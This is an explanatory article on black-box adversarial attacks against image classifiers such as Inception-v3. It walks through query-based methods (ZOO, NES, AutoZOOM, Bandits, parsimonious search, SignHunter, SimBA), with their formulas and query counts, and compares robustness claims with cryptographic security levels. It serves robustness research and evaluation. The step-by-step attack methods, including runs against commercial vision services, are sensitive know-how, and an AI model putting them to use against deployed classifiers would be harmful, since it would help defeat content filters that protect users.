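# The falling number of queries needed for black-box adversarial examples, compared with progress in cryptanalysis

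## Black-box attacks, query counts and security levels

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, gets it wrong. Most research uses photographs, altered so that they look the same to a person but the classifier labels them as a different object. A black-box attack finds such inputs without any view of the classifier's inner workings. The attacker sends a picture, reads the answer, alters the picture a little and sends it again. Each picture sent and answered counts as one query, and researchers rate black-box attacks largely by how many queries they need for each original picture.

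The number of queries needed for a black-box adversarial example has fallen steeply. In 2017, the first attacks of this kind used hundreds of thousands of queries per image. By 2020, attacks that tried random changes and kept the helpful ones needed a few hundred or fewer, and some later attacks, prepared in advance on other models, needed fewer than ten. Cryptographers have seen similar declines. They state how much work it should take to break a cipher, and other cryptographers later sometimes find a way to do it with less.

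### How small is a small change?

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, holds grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each digit is 784 numbers, which attackers usually scale to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Photographs are much longer lists. Inception-v3, an image classifier that many attack papers target, takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 numbers (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017, *ZOO*).

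An attacker altering an MNIST image of a 7 may change any of its 784 pixel values, but only up to a perturbation bound, epsilon. There are two common ways to measure the change. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. With an l-infinity bound of 0.05, the attacker can make all 784 pixels lighter or darker at once, each by up to about 13 of the usual 256 grey levels. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all 784 values change by 0.05, the l2 norm is 0.05 × √784 = 1.4. With an l2 bound of 1.4, the attacker could instead change just two pixels from black almost to white, which would exceed the l-infinity bound of 0.05.

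An epsilon can only be interpreted alongside the norm and the image size. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers usually sort into 1,000 classes, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) allows an epsilon of 0.05 in the l-infinity norm and 5 in the l2 norm. Spread evenly over the 268,203 numbers in an image, an l2 change of 5 moves each one by only about 0.01.

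The bound keeps changes small enough that the right answer stays the same. A picture of a 7 still shows a 7, so any other answer is an error. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that real attackers face no such limit. Someone disguising malware, for example, needs the program to keep working but does not care how much of the file changes. They defend the bounds by arguing that a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too.

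The attacker also has to choose what kind of error to cause. The classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. An untargeted attack on an image of a 7 succeeds when any other digit scores highest. A targeted attack succeeds only when one chosen digit, say 2, scores highest, so it fails if the classifier reads the 7 as a 1. Targeted attacks are strictly harder, so their query counts are not directly comparable with those of untargeted attacks.

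### What the attacker sees, and what he owns

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The most knowledgeable attacker has the classifier's weights, the numbers set by training. With them he can compute the gradient, which measures how much raising each input number would help or hurt the attack. This is a white-box attack, and it needs no queries because the attacker can run a copy of the model on his own machine.

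An attacker without the weights has to rely on what the classifier returns for each query. In a score-based attack, the attacker uses the classifier's scores. Suppose the 7 gets 0.80 for "7" and 0.15 for "1". The margin, which is the gap between the true class and its nearest rival, is 0.65. The attacker lightens a small patch, queries again, and gets 0.76 and 0.18. The margin has fallen to 0.58, so he keeps the change and tries another patch. When the margin drops below zero, he has an adversarial example.

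A decision-based attack works even when the classifier returns only the label. If the label is "7" both before and after a patch, the attacker has used a query and learned only that the patch was not enough. He needs another way to tell which changes bring him closer. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that starts from a picture already in the target class and works back towards the original. At each step it sends many randomly disturbed copies of the current picture and uses the fraction that receive the target label as a rough substitute for the missing score. Each such estimate takes a whole batch of queries.

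"Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" (Ilyas et al., 2018) reports how the number of queries depends on what the model returns. The attacks on Inception-v3 used an l-infinity bound of 0.05 and aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class. When the model returned all its scores, the median attack took 11,550 queries and 99.2% of attacks succeeded. When it returned only the top label and its score, the median was 49,624 and 93.6% succeeded. When it returned only the top label, the median was about 2.7 million and 90% succeeded, though this test used 100 pictures and the other two used 1,000. The median rose more than 200-fold although the network and its weights stayed the same. A query count therefore describes a model together with its interface and an attack, and a developer can raise it by hiding the scores without making the model any better at recognising pictures.

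All three situations occur in commercial services. Ilyas and colleagues report that, at the time, Clarifai's detector of indecent images returned a probability, Google's Cloud Vision service returned loosely defined scores for a handful of top classes, and Google Photos showed labels with no scores. Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, 11,550 queries cost less than $30, and 2.7 million cost about $6,500. Attackers who see only labels now need far fewer queries than they did then, but still more than other attackers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, a 2026 paper on detecting attackers by their queries, puts the number at up to tens of thousands of closely similar queries.

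The attacker may also own a surrogate model (older papers call it a substitute), a classifier that does a similar job to the attacked model. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a picture built to fool one model also fools another. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a pure transfer attack as one in which the attacker builds the picture entirely on the surrogate and sends the attacked model no queries while doing so. Whether the picture then fools the attacked model depends on luck and on how similar the two models are, and targeted examples transfer poorly. An attacker can also combine transfer with queries, using the surrogate to choose which changes to try first and queries to check them.

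A surrogate is one kind of prior, meaning anything the attacker assumes about the model or its gradient before sending the first query. Even the assumption that neighbouring pixels matter in similar ways is a prior. Priors save queries, but some require work that the query count leaves out. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that counting the queries saved by a surrogate leaves out the resources needed to train it, which are large for a dataset the size of ImageNet. Some attackers train the surrogate on the attacked model's outputs, which also takes queries, though these come before work on any particular picture starts.

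### How papers report a count

Attacks need only a few queries for some images and very many for others, so researchers stop each run after a fixed number of queries, called the query budget. For score-based attacks on ImageNet, the budget is conventionally 10,000. The failure rate is the share of images for which the attack found no adversarial example within the budget. Papers usually report it with the average and median number of queries over successful runs only.

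In a hypothetical example, an attack on five images takes 10, 20, 30, 40 and 4,900 queries. The median is 30, but the average is 1,000 because one image accounts for nearly all the queries. If the same attack is limited to 1,000 queries per image, the fifth run fails.

| Budget | Failure rate | Average, successes only | Median, successes only | Average, failures counted at the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
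| 10,000 | 0% | 1,000 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 25 | 25 | 220 |

The smaller budget makes the average over successes forty times better, even though the attack is the same. The last column, which researchers call a censored mean, is harder to make look artificially good, but it still depends on the budget.

The same thing happens with real attacks. In the l2 tests on Inception-v3 by Andriushchenko and colleagues, their own attack averaged 1,100 queries and an older rival, SimBA, averaged 651. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the pictures and the newer attack on 7.1%, so the newer attack's average included hard pictures that SimBA's left out. On the pictures that every attack in the comparison solved, the newer attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647. Medians have the same weakness. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) raised the success rate of an attack on another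 network from 85% to 98%, and its median rose from 335 to 756 queries because the newly solved pictures needed many queries.

One step of an attack can take more than one query. SimBA uses about 1.4 to 1.5 queries per step, so a paper that counts steps instead of queries understates the number of queries SimBA needs.

The relevant figure depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who needs to get just one picture, of any kind, past a filter can choose an easy one, so even the median overstates the number of queries needed. If it has to be a particular picture, the attacker may need the 4,900 queries. For a large batch, the total depends on the average, including failures. The most complete report is a curve showing the share of pictures the attack has solved at each query budget up to the cap. The other figures summarize all or part of that curve.

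### Security levels, and the question about queries

Cryptographers measure the work an attack takes on a single scale, bits of security strength. Under the *security strength* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a system has a strength of N bits if breaking it takes 2ᴺ operations. Each extra bit doubles the work, and ten extra bits multiply it by about a thousand. In *Determining Strengths For Public Keys Used For Exchanging Symmetric Keys*, Orman and Hoffman (2004) calculate strength by estimating the smallest number of operations an attacker must do and taking its base-two logarithm. A cipher with a 128-bit key has a strength of at most 128 bits, because an attacker can always try all 2¹²⁸ keys.

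The difficulty is in the words "smallest" and "forced". Nobody can prove for the common ciphers that no cheaper attack exists, so there are two numbers to keep apart. The security claim is the level that the designers set out to reach. The cost of the best known attack is whatever cryptanalysts, the people who try to break ciphers, have got it down to so far. When that cost falls below the claim, cryptographers call the cipher broken, even if nobody could carry the attack out. Aumasson (2019), in *Too Much Crypto*, thinks this a poor habit, since an attack with 2²³⁴ operations on a cipher that claims 256 bits changes nothing for its users. For them what counts is the security margin, the distance between the cost of the best known attack and the cost an attacker can afford. (Cipher designers, Aumasson included, often measure the margin in rounds, the repeated scrambling steps of a cipher,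 as the gap between the rounds that cryptanalysts have reached and the rounds in the full design.)

"Robust to 10,000 queries" could mean that no method can find an adversarial example in 10,000 queries or fewer, or only that the methods tried at the time did not. Only the first would protect against later attacks, but running attacks cannot establish it, because failing to find an attack that works does not show that none exists. Carlini and colleagues call robustness "a negative goal" for this reason.

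The number of queries an attack needs matters to an attacker who pays for each one and risks being noticed. There is still a case for not counting queries. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that if two defences are equally robust, but adversarial examples take one second to generate against one and ten seconds against the other, the extra time does not make the second more robust. By that standard, a high query count is only a delay. However, a cipher's strength is also only a delay, though a far longer one. A query count is useful as long as it doesn't fall after it is measured, but so far better algorithms have kept lowering it, which makes it unclear what "robust to N queries" means.

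## Estimating gradients from queries

The first score-based attacks copied the white-box attack, which at each step moves every pixel a little in the direction given by the gradient. Without the model's weights, the attacker has to measure the gradient by brightening one pixel slightly, sending the picture and checking how much the score changes. The total number of queries is the number per step multiplied by the number of steps. The attacks of 2017 and 2018 reduced first one of these factors and then the other.

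### ZOO: one pixel at a time

Chen and colleagues called their 2017 attack ZOO, for zeroth order optimization, which means minimizing a function from its values alone, without its derivatives. They took the function from a strong white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner. The attacker looks for the picture x that minimizes

‖x − x₀‖² + c · f(x)

Here x₀ is the original picture, and the first term is the squared l2 size of the change. The second term, f, is a penalty that falls to zero when the attack succeeds, and the constant c sets the balance between the two. In a targeted attack, f is the logarithm of the highest score among the other classes minus the logarithm of the target's score, with a floor at zero. Chen and colleagues use logarithms because a well-trained classifier often gives one class nearly all the probability, which leaves the other scores too small to guide the search. The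 attacker tries to make the change small, but the formula sets no fixed limit (epsilon) on its size, which complicates every later comparison with ZOO.

To minimize the function, the attacker needs the slope of f for each of the picture's numbers. ZOO uses the symmetric difference quotient:

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

The symbol eᵢ stands for a picture that is 0 everywhere except for a 1 at position i. The attacker sends the current picture twice, once with the number at position i raised by h = 0.0001 and once with it lowered by h. If f is 2.0003 for the first query and 1.9999 for the second, the slope is 0.0004 / 0.0002 = 2. Raising the number at position i would increase f, which the attacker wants to reduce, so the attacker lowers that number.

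Each number takes two queries, so one full gradient for the 268,203 numbers in an Inception-v3 picture takes 536,406. Chen and colleagues put one evaluation of the network at tens of milliseconds on a single graphics card. At ten milliseconds each, run one after another, the queries for a single gradient work out to about an hour and a half, and a targeted attack can need hundreds of gradient steps. Comparing each altered picture with the same unaltered one takes about half as many queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, count 268,204 per gradient for this method, which is still far too many.

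ZOO avoids most of these queries in four ways. The first is coordinate descent. The attacker picks 128 numbers at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries, changes those numbers and moves on to another batch, without waiting for a full gradient.

He also searches for a coarse perturbation, 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, and enlarges it to 299 × 299 by interpolation before adding it to the photograph. The perturbation is blurry, but the photograph keeps its full detail. This reduces the search from 268,203 numbers to 3,072, a factor of 87.

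A space that small may contain no adversarial example. For difficult images, Chen and colleagues therefore use a "hierarchical attack". The attacker starts at 32 × 32. When progress stalls, the attacker enlarges the current perturbation to 64 × 64, and later to 128 × 128, and continues the search from there.

In the larger spaces, the attacker also stops choosing numbers evenly at random. He divides the picture into 8 × 8 regions and more often tries those where the changes have been largest so far. He uses this importance sampling because pixels near the main object usually matter more than pixels in the corners.

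Chen and colleagues report iterations and minutes instead of queries, but the query limit can be calculated from their settings. In the untargeted test they attacked 150 ImageNet photographs in the 32 × 32 space and stopped each attack after 1,500 iterations, or about 20 minutes. That cap is 1,500 × 128 × 2 = 384,000 queries, fewer than estimating one full gradient would take. The attack succeeded on 88.9% of the photographs, with an average l2 change of 1.20, about three times the white-box attack's 0.37.

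The targeted test used a picture of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed. Inception-v3 classified it as a bagel with 97.0% confidence, and the attack had to make the network classify it as a grand piano, which had an initial probability of 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, which works out to about 3.9 million queries at 256 per iteration. Without importance sampling, it first succeeded at iteration 17,403, or about 4.5 million queries. Without the hierarchical attack, it did not succeed within 20,000 iterations, or 5.1 million queries. The test used only one picture, chosen for its difficulty, so 3.9 million is not a typical query count.

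Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, later counted ZOO's queries directly on 50 ImageNet photographs. On average, ZOO needed 271,628 queries to reach its first success for untargeted attacks and 2,226,405 for targeted ones. The untargeted average equals about 1,060 iterations, which is consistent with the cap of 1,500 that Chen and colleagues had set.

### NES: random directions

Each pair of queries in ZOO measures the slope along one pixel, and most single pixels hardly affect the score. Ilyas and colleagues changed all the pixels at once. The attacker generates an image of random noise, u, and queries the model twice, once with a small amount of u added to the current image and once with the same amount subtracted. The difference between the two scores shows how steeply the target class's probability rises in the direction of u.

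Suppose a picture has only two pixels and the true gradient of the score is (3, 1). Along the direction (1, −1), the slope is 3 − 1 = 2. Multiplying the direction by its slope gives a first estimate of (2, −2). The second pixel has the wrong sign, but moving each pixel one unit according to the estimated signs still raises the score by 2, compared with 4 for the best possible move. Along a second direction, (1, 1), the slope is 4, which gives an estimate of (4, 4). The average of the two estimates is (3, 1), the true gradient.

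The estimator that Ilyas and colleagues use does the same with n directions:

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

P is the probability of the target class, σ is the amount of noise (0.001 in their tests), and each number in uᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. The difference in brackets, divided by 2σ, is approximately the slope along uᵢ. That slope is a sum over all pixels of each pixel's gradient value times its noise value. When the attacker multiplies the sum by uᵢ and averages over many draws, the other pixels' contributions to each pixel's estimate cancel because the noise values are independent, leaving that pixel's own gradient value. The estimate is therefore right on average for any number of directions, but a single estimate from few directions is very noisy. The distribution of the noise matters little. *A note on hyperparameters in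 black-box adversarial examples* (2018) found that attacks succeeded about as well with values of plus or minus one as with normally distributed ones.

NES stands for natural evolution strategies, an older optimization method that arrives at the same formula in another way. The attacker raises the average score of a cloud of noisy copies of the picture, rather than the score of the picture alone. The gradient of that average is the average of P(x + σu) · u / σ, which contains no derivatives of P. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the NES paper, showed that using the noise in opposite pairs turns this into finite differences along random directions. The pairs also make the estimate far less noisy. Without them, every term would include the picture's current score multiplied by random noise and divided by σ, which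 is 0.001. That part cancels within each opposite pair, but without pairs it averages out to zero only over very many draws.

The attacker then takes an ordinary white-box step with the estimated gradient:

x ← clip(x + η · sign(ĝ))

Each number in the picture moves up or down by η, which is 0.01, according to the sign of its estimated slope. The clip operation pulls back any number that has moved more than epsilon from its original value. This procedure is called projected gradient descent, and it differs from the white-box version only in the source of the gradient.

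Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy pictures per step, made from 25 random directions and their opposites. In a space of 268,203 dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles to one another, so each pair measures something new, but the 25 pairs together capture only about 25/268,203 of the gradient's squared length. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about 0.01, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

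The attack still works, partly because the perturbation bound is generous. If every number in the picture moves by the full epsilon of 0.05, the l2 size of the change is 0.05 × √268,203, or about 26. The white-box attack in the ZOO experiments needed an average of 0.37 for an untargeted success. With that much room, an attack can succeed even if most of each step is wasted. *Prior Convictions* directly tests how much error an attack tolerates, by moving each of 1,000 random ImageNet pictures by a single step of 0.05. The step used the correct sign of the gradient for a random 20% of the numbers and a random sign for the rest. More than 60% of the pictures were misclassified.

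This attack's median was 11,550 queries when the model returned all its scores, which works out to 231 steps of 50 queries. The 2017 version, with the same bound and a cap of one million queries, reports a mean of 24,780, more than double the median. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures with 3,072 numbers each, it reports a 99.6% success rate with a mean of 4,910 queries. The ImageNet pictures have 87 times as many numbers but took only about five times as many queries. The two networks also differ in design and number of classes, so the ratio is only a hint, but an attack that measured each pixel separately would have scaled very differently.

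The NES papers claim that their attack needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than ZOO. Ilyas and colleagues did not compare the two directly, because ZOO minimizes an l2 change while their attack works within an l-infinity bound. The mean query count for NES is about 90 times smaller than the targeted mean that Tu and colleagues measured for ZOO. Some of this difference comes from the l-infinity bound of 0.05, which allows a far larger total change than ZOO typically produced. The two means were also measured on different images.

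*NATTACK* (2019) found that NES is also less dependable on some networks than on others, probably because some networks' scores change too abruptly from one picture to the next for small differences to give a stable slope.

### AutoZOOM: a smaller space and two queries per step

A step in NES takes as many queries for a large picture as for a small one, but the number of steps can still grow with the size of the picture. Tu and colleagues draw on a result from optimization theory that the error remaining after T steps along estimated gradients shrinks in proportion to √(d/T), where d is the number of values the attacker is searching over. If d is four times larger, the attacker needs four times as many steps to get equally close. Their attack, AutoZOOM, therefore combines ZOO's coarse perturbation with random directions.

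Its estimator for one direction is

g = b · [f(x + βu) − f(x)] / β · u

where u is a random direction of length one, β is a small distance and b is a scaling factor. The attacker can average this over q directions, and because all of them share the query at x, a step costs q + 1 queries. Tu and colleagues set q to 1 until the attack first succeeds, so each step costs two queries, against 256 for a ZOO batch. After the first success, the attacker uses more directions per step to shrink the change. In their tests the benefit levelled off at q = 4.

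They support the choice of q with a theorem that bounds the estimate's error. When b equals q, the main term of the bound is about four times the squared length of the true gradient, whatever the size of the picture. This guarantee is weak because guessing a gradient of zero would give an error equal to the squared length, so the case for using a single direction rests on the experiments.

The coarse perturbation comes in two versions. One enlarges a 32 × 32 picture of changes by interpolation, as ZOO does. The other uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures into a few numbers and rebuild them, and the attacker keeps only the half that rebuilds. Tu and colleagues expected this half to produce perturbations shaped more like real objects. These are their results on Inception-v3, for the same 50 photographs:

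| Goal | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries to first success | Mean l2 change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | ZOO | 76% | 2,226,405 | 0.000043 |
| Targeted | AutoZOOM, interpolation | 100% | 14,229 | 0.000126 |
| Targeted | AutoZOOM, autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 | 0.000136 |
| Untargeted | ZOO | 94% | 271,628 | 0.000023 |
| Untargeted | AutoZOOM, interpolation | 100% | 1,695 | 0.000030 |

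The number of queries fell by a factor of about 160 for both goals. The reduction came from measuring one random direction across the whole perturbation instead of 128 separate numbers. It did not come from the smaller search space, because ZOO also searched the 32 × 32 space in this comparison.

AutoZOOM still needed the smaller space. When Tu and colleagues ran it on all 268,203 pixel values, it did not succeed within 200,000 queries. On the much smaller MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, shrinking the space saved only 35% to 40% of the queries. This fits the theory, since a small image has fewer dimensions to remove.

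The comparison slightly favors AutoZOOM, because in the targeted test its first successes changed the image about three times as much as ZOO's did, and larger changes take fewer queries to find. Tu and colleagues also counted the queries needed to bring the change below a common threshold. The gap was almost the same (2,296,294 for ZOO against 15,064 for AutoZOOM), but that threshold was several times looser than what ZOO had already achieved. ZOO's mean query count on MNIST also ranged from 35,738 to 13,325 depending on the initial weight on the penalty f, and Tu and colleagues calculated their percentage savings from the highest count. Even compared with the lowest, AutoZOOM with interpolation needed 95% fewer queries.

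The autoencoder added only about 5% on ImageNet, although Tu and colleagues had trained it on about 9,000 images from the same ten classes as the test images and the targets. They recommend interpolation for most purposes because it needs no training.

### Bandits: what the attacker already knows

The attacks so far treat the gradient at each step as completely unknown. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry prove that NES is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. But they also measured two regularities that give attackers some information about it before the first query at any new step.

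The first concerns time. The picture changes little from one step to the next, so its gradient should change little as well. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry compared the true gradients at successive steps of NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The cosine between them was typically about 0.9, and the gradients stayed correlated even when the steps were much larger. Apart from some momentum, NES discards its estimate after each step, so it uses new queries to recover information it mostly had.

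The other regularity is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, just as they tend to have similar colours. Averaging the gradient over square tiles, even fairly large ones, therefore roughly preserves its direction. With tiles of 6 × 6 pixels, the attacker estimates one number per tile and colour, which works out to about 7,450 numbers instead of 268,203. ZOO and AutoZOOM had used the same idea by searching for coarse perturbations. *Prior Convictions* treats it as a form of prior knowledge, the data prior, alongside the time prior.

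To use both, the attack borrows from bandit problems. These are games played in rounds, where the player chooses an action, learns only how well that action did, and has to carry what he learned into the next round. Here the action is a guess at the gradient, v. In each round the attacker draws random noise u and checks whether his guess would be better if he tilted it towards u or away from it:

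Δ = [L(x + s(v + δu)) − L(x + s(v − δu))] / (δs) · u

L is the classifier's loss on the correct class, which an untargeted attacker wants to raise, s is a small distance and δ sets how far he tilts the guess. He then updates the guess and moves the picture along it:

v ← v + η · Δ

x ← x + h · v / ‖v‖

These are the updates for an l2 bound. For an l-infinity bound, a different rule keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1. The attack uses the time prior by starting the next round from the new v. It uses the data prior by storing only one number per tile in v and u, which the attacker enlarges to full size only when building a query.

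Each round uses two queries, after which the attack updates the image. In the same experiments, NES used 100 samples per step under the l-infinity bound and 10 under the l2 bound. A single bandit round estimates the gradient much less accurately than 100 samples do, but the errors partly cancel over many rounds because v accumulates the estimates.

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested untargeted attacks on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 10,000 queries each. On Inception-v3 they found:

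| Bound | Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, own successes | Mean queries, pictures NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| l-infinity | Bandits, time prior | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| l-infinity | Bandits, both priors | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
| l2 | NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| l2 | Bandits, time prior | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| l2 | Bandits, both priors | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

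On the pictures that NES solved, the time prior alone saved 30% of the queries under the l-infinity bound and 18% under the l2 bound. Adding the tiles saved a further 42% and 59%. The tiles therefore gave the larger saving, at least when added second, and the table has no run with tiles alone that would separate the two effects completely. Together the priors made the attack about 2.5 times as efficient as NES under the l-infinity bound and 2.9 times under the l2 bound. (The paper's text gives the l2 factor as 5, which does not match its own table.)

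The gain depended on the network. Under the l-infinity bound, the attack with both priors also needed about half as many queries as NES on ResNet-50 and VGG16, and failed less often on both. Under the l2 bound on VGG16, it failed on 17.2% of pictures against 11.6% for NES, and it saved almost no queries on the pictures that NES solved (1,219 against 1,244). Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry had tuned the settings on Inception-v3 and reused them unchanged, so better tuning might improve these results. But a real attacker also has to choose settings before knowing the network, and the table does not include any queries used for tuning.

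### Where the savings came from

Later attacks have kept much of this approach. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, lists several relatives of NES. AdvFlow replaces the normally distributed noise with noise from a trained model, ZO-signSGD uses only the signs of the estimates to limit the effect of errors, and SignHunter searches for the signs directly by divide and conquer. *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reuses the scores from the gradient estimate to estimate how sensitive the classifier's probabilities are to each change, then rescales the step to match, without extra queries. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) still uses NES, ZO-signSGD and Bandits as interchangeable parts of a newer attack. Attackers with a surrogate model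 can also use its gradient as a prior, instead of or alongside the two priors above.

On an Inception-v3 picture, one step takes 536,406 queries if the attacker measures the slope for every number in the picture separately, 256 with a ZOO batch, 50 with NES, and two with AutoZOOM or Bandits. Random directions made the number of queries per step independent of the number of pixels. Coarse perturbations and tiles then limited how much the number of steps grew with the number of pixels, and the time prior meant that attackers no longer had to estimate each gradient from scratch. All of these attacks still use some queries only to measure a slope. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defending against score-based attacks, reports that the strongest ones now need only dozens of queries, and some of the attacks it lists do not estimate a gradient.

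## Random search on the edge of the allowed perturbation

ZOO, NES and Bandits estimate a slope and then take a small step along it. In 2019, several groups dropped the estimate. They argued that under an l-infinity bound, the attacker only needs to know whether to raise or lower each pixel value. The attacker can find out by trying full-sized changes and keeping the ones that help.

### Why a plus or a minus is enough

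An l-infinity bound confines the perturbation to a box, because each of the picture's numbers can move by at most epsilon in either direction. Close to the original picture x, a perturbation d changes the classifier's loss by roughly a weighted sum, with the gradient g as the weights:

loss(x + d) ≈ loss(x) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …

In a two-pixel picture with a gradient of (3, 1) and an epsilon of 0.05, raising both pixels by 0.05 increases the loss by 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. Raising the second pixel by only 0.02, because its slope is smaller, would increase the loss by only 0.17. It would not let the first pixel change any more, since this norm limits each pixel separately. The best perturbation is therefore a corner of the box, where every pixel has changed by exactly plus or minus epsilon. The size of a pixel's slope affects how much the pixel adds to the loss, but not which way to move it.

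A real network's loss is not linear, so the argument is only approximate. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, tested this by running a white-box attack on CIFAR-10 images until the attack stopped improving. Most of the pixel changes ended at plus or minus epsilon, and results on ImageNet were similar.

Searching the corners also gets more out of each query, because every query tests a complete candidate perturbation. It may fool the classifier, and if it doesn't, the attacker can still tell from its score whether the latest change helped. NES adds noise that leaves the picture almost unchanged, so its queries hardly ever fool the classifier and give the attacker only information.

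The allowed perturbation of an Inception-v3 picture has 2^268,203 corners, but the attacker does not need the best one. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) repeated a test from *Prior Convictions* in which some of the signs are random. With correct signs for only the 30% of numbers with the steepest slopes, they fooled the network on about 70% of the pictures. They cite a proof that even an attacker who could ask how many of his n signs were wrong would need at least n / log₂(n + 1) questions to find them all, or about 14,900 for an Inception-v3 picture. The attacks below usually finish in a few hundred queries, using a small part of that information.

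### Blocks, halves and single directions

The attack by Moon and colleagues, usually called the parsimonious attack, starts with every colour value in the picture lowered by epsilon and looks for blocks of values to raise instead. The attacker works on a 256 × 256 pattern, later stretched to the picture's size, and cuts each of its three colour channels into squares of 32 × 32 pixels, which makes 192 blocks. One query per block shows how much the loss would rise if the attacker flipped that block to plus epsilon.

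Each flip changes how the network responds to the other blocks, but measuring them all again would take nearly 192 queries per flip. The attacker therefore keeps the old measurements in a ranked list and measures only the top block again. If it still ranks first, he flips it. Otherwise, he puts it back in the list with its new value. In a second pass, he looks for flips worth undoing. He then splits every block into four and repeats the process on the finer grid. He handles the blocks in batches of 64 to avoid making 192 queries before changing anything.

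The shortcut is exact only if flipping other blocks never increases a block's gain, a property called submodularity. Moon and colleagues show that the loss lacks this property with a two-pixel example, in which flipping one pixel gains 0.57 if the other is down and 1.43 if it is up. They rely on the property holding approximately, and support this with a test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, where greedy flipping reached about the same loss as a white-box attack.

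With an epsilon of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, the parsimonious attack fooled Inception-v3 on 98.5% of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, with a mean of 722 queries and a median of 237. Bandits succeeded on 94.9% of the same pictures, with a mean of 1,030 and a median of 286. On the pictures that NES could solve, the means were 376 for the parsimonious attack, 603 for Bandits and 1,660 for NES. The parsimonious attack has one setting, the size of the first blocks. Its results were almost the same when Moon and colleagues changed that size, whereas those of Bandits varied more with its settings. Low sensitivity to settings helps an attacker, because tuning on the target uses queries.

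SignHunter, the attack by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, has no settings. The attacker guesses a sign for every number, for example all plus, and queries the picture at that corner. He then flips all the signs, then each half of the list, each quarter, each eighth and so on, keeping each flip that does not lower the loss.

In the best case, this method settles every sign in three queries, while flipping one number at a time would take 268,204. Suppose all the slopes have the same size, and the starting guess is right throughout the first half of the list and wrong throughout the second. Flipping everything makes the guess wrong in the first half and right in the second. Flipping the first half then makes it right everywhere. The third flip, of the second half, lowers the loss, so the attacker undoes it.

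Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that SignHunter, given enough queries to finish all its halvings, does at least as well as a white-box attack that takes one step along the true signs of the gradient. The proof assumes that the loss is nearly linear, and finishing the halvings on an ImageNet picture would take more than half a million queries. Within 10,000 queries, the evidence for SignHunter is experimental. On a standard MNIST classifier, with an epsilon of 0.3, it fooled the network on every picture, using an average of 12 queries.

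An l2 bound has no such corners, because all the pixels share one allowance. But Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) found in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker can do without gradient estimates there too. Their attack, SimBA, picks a random direction from a fixed list, adds a small amount of it to the picture and keeps the change if the probability of the correct class drops. Otherwise it tries subtracting the same amount, and if that also fails, it discards the direction.

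The directions are orthogonal and the attacker never reuses one, so after T accepted steps of size s, the perturbation has an l2 norm of s√T. With the step size of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, the norm reaches 5 after 625 accepted steps.

In the simplest version, each direction is a single colour value of one pixel. SimBA-DCT instead uses smooth wave patterns from the discrete cosine transform, which writes a picture as a sum of waves, and the attacker starts with the broadest eighth of them. Either adding or subtracting the direction lowered the correct class's probability for 98% of the wave directions, compared with 73% of the single-pixel directions. On ResNet-50, the median number of queries fell from 944 with pixels to 582 with waves.

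In targeted attacks, the wave-based SimBA-DCT needed a lower median number of queries than the pixel version (4,854 against 7,038), but it failed on about 2.5% of the pictures even after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on every picture. Better directions do not seem to help much further. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) built a list of directions from gradients and found that it did about as well as a well-tuned list of waves.

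Guo and colleagues also ran SimBA against Google's Cloud Vision service on 50 pictures, trying to remove the service's top three labels for each. It succeeded on about 70% within 5,000 queries per picture, which cost $7.50 at the price they quote of $1.50 per 1,000.

### Square Attack, step by step

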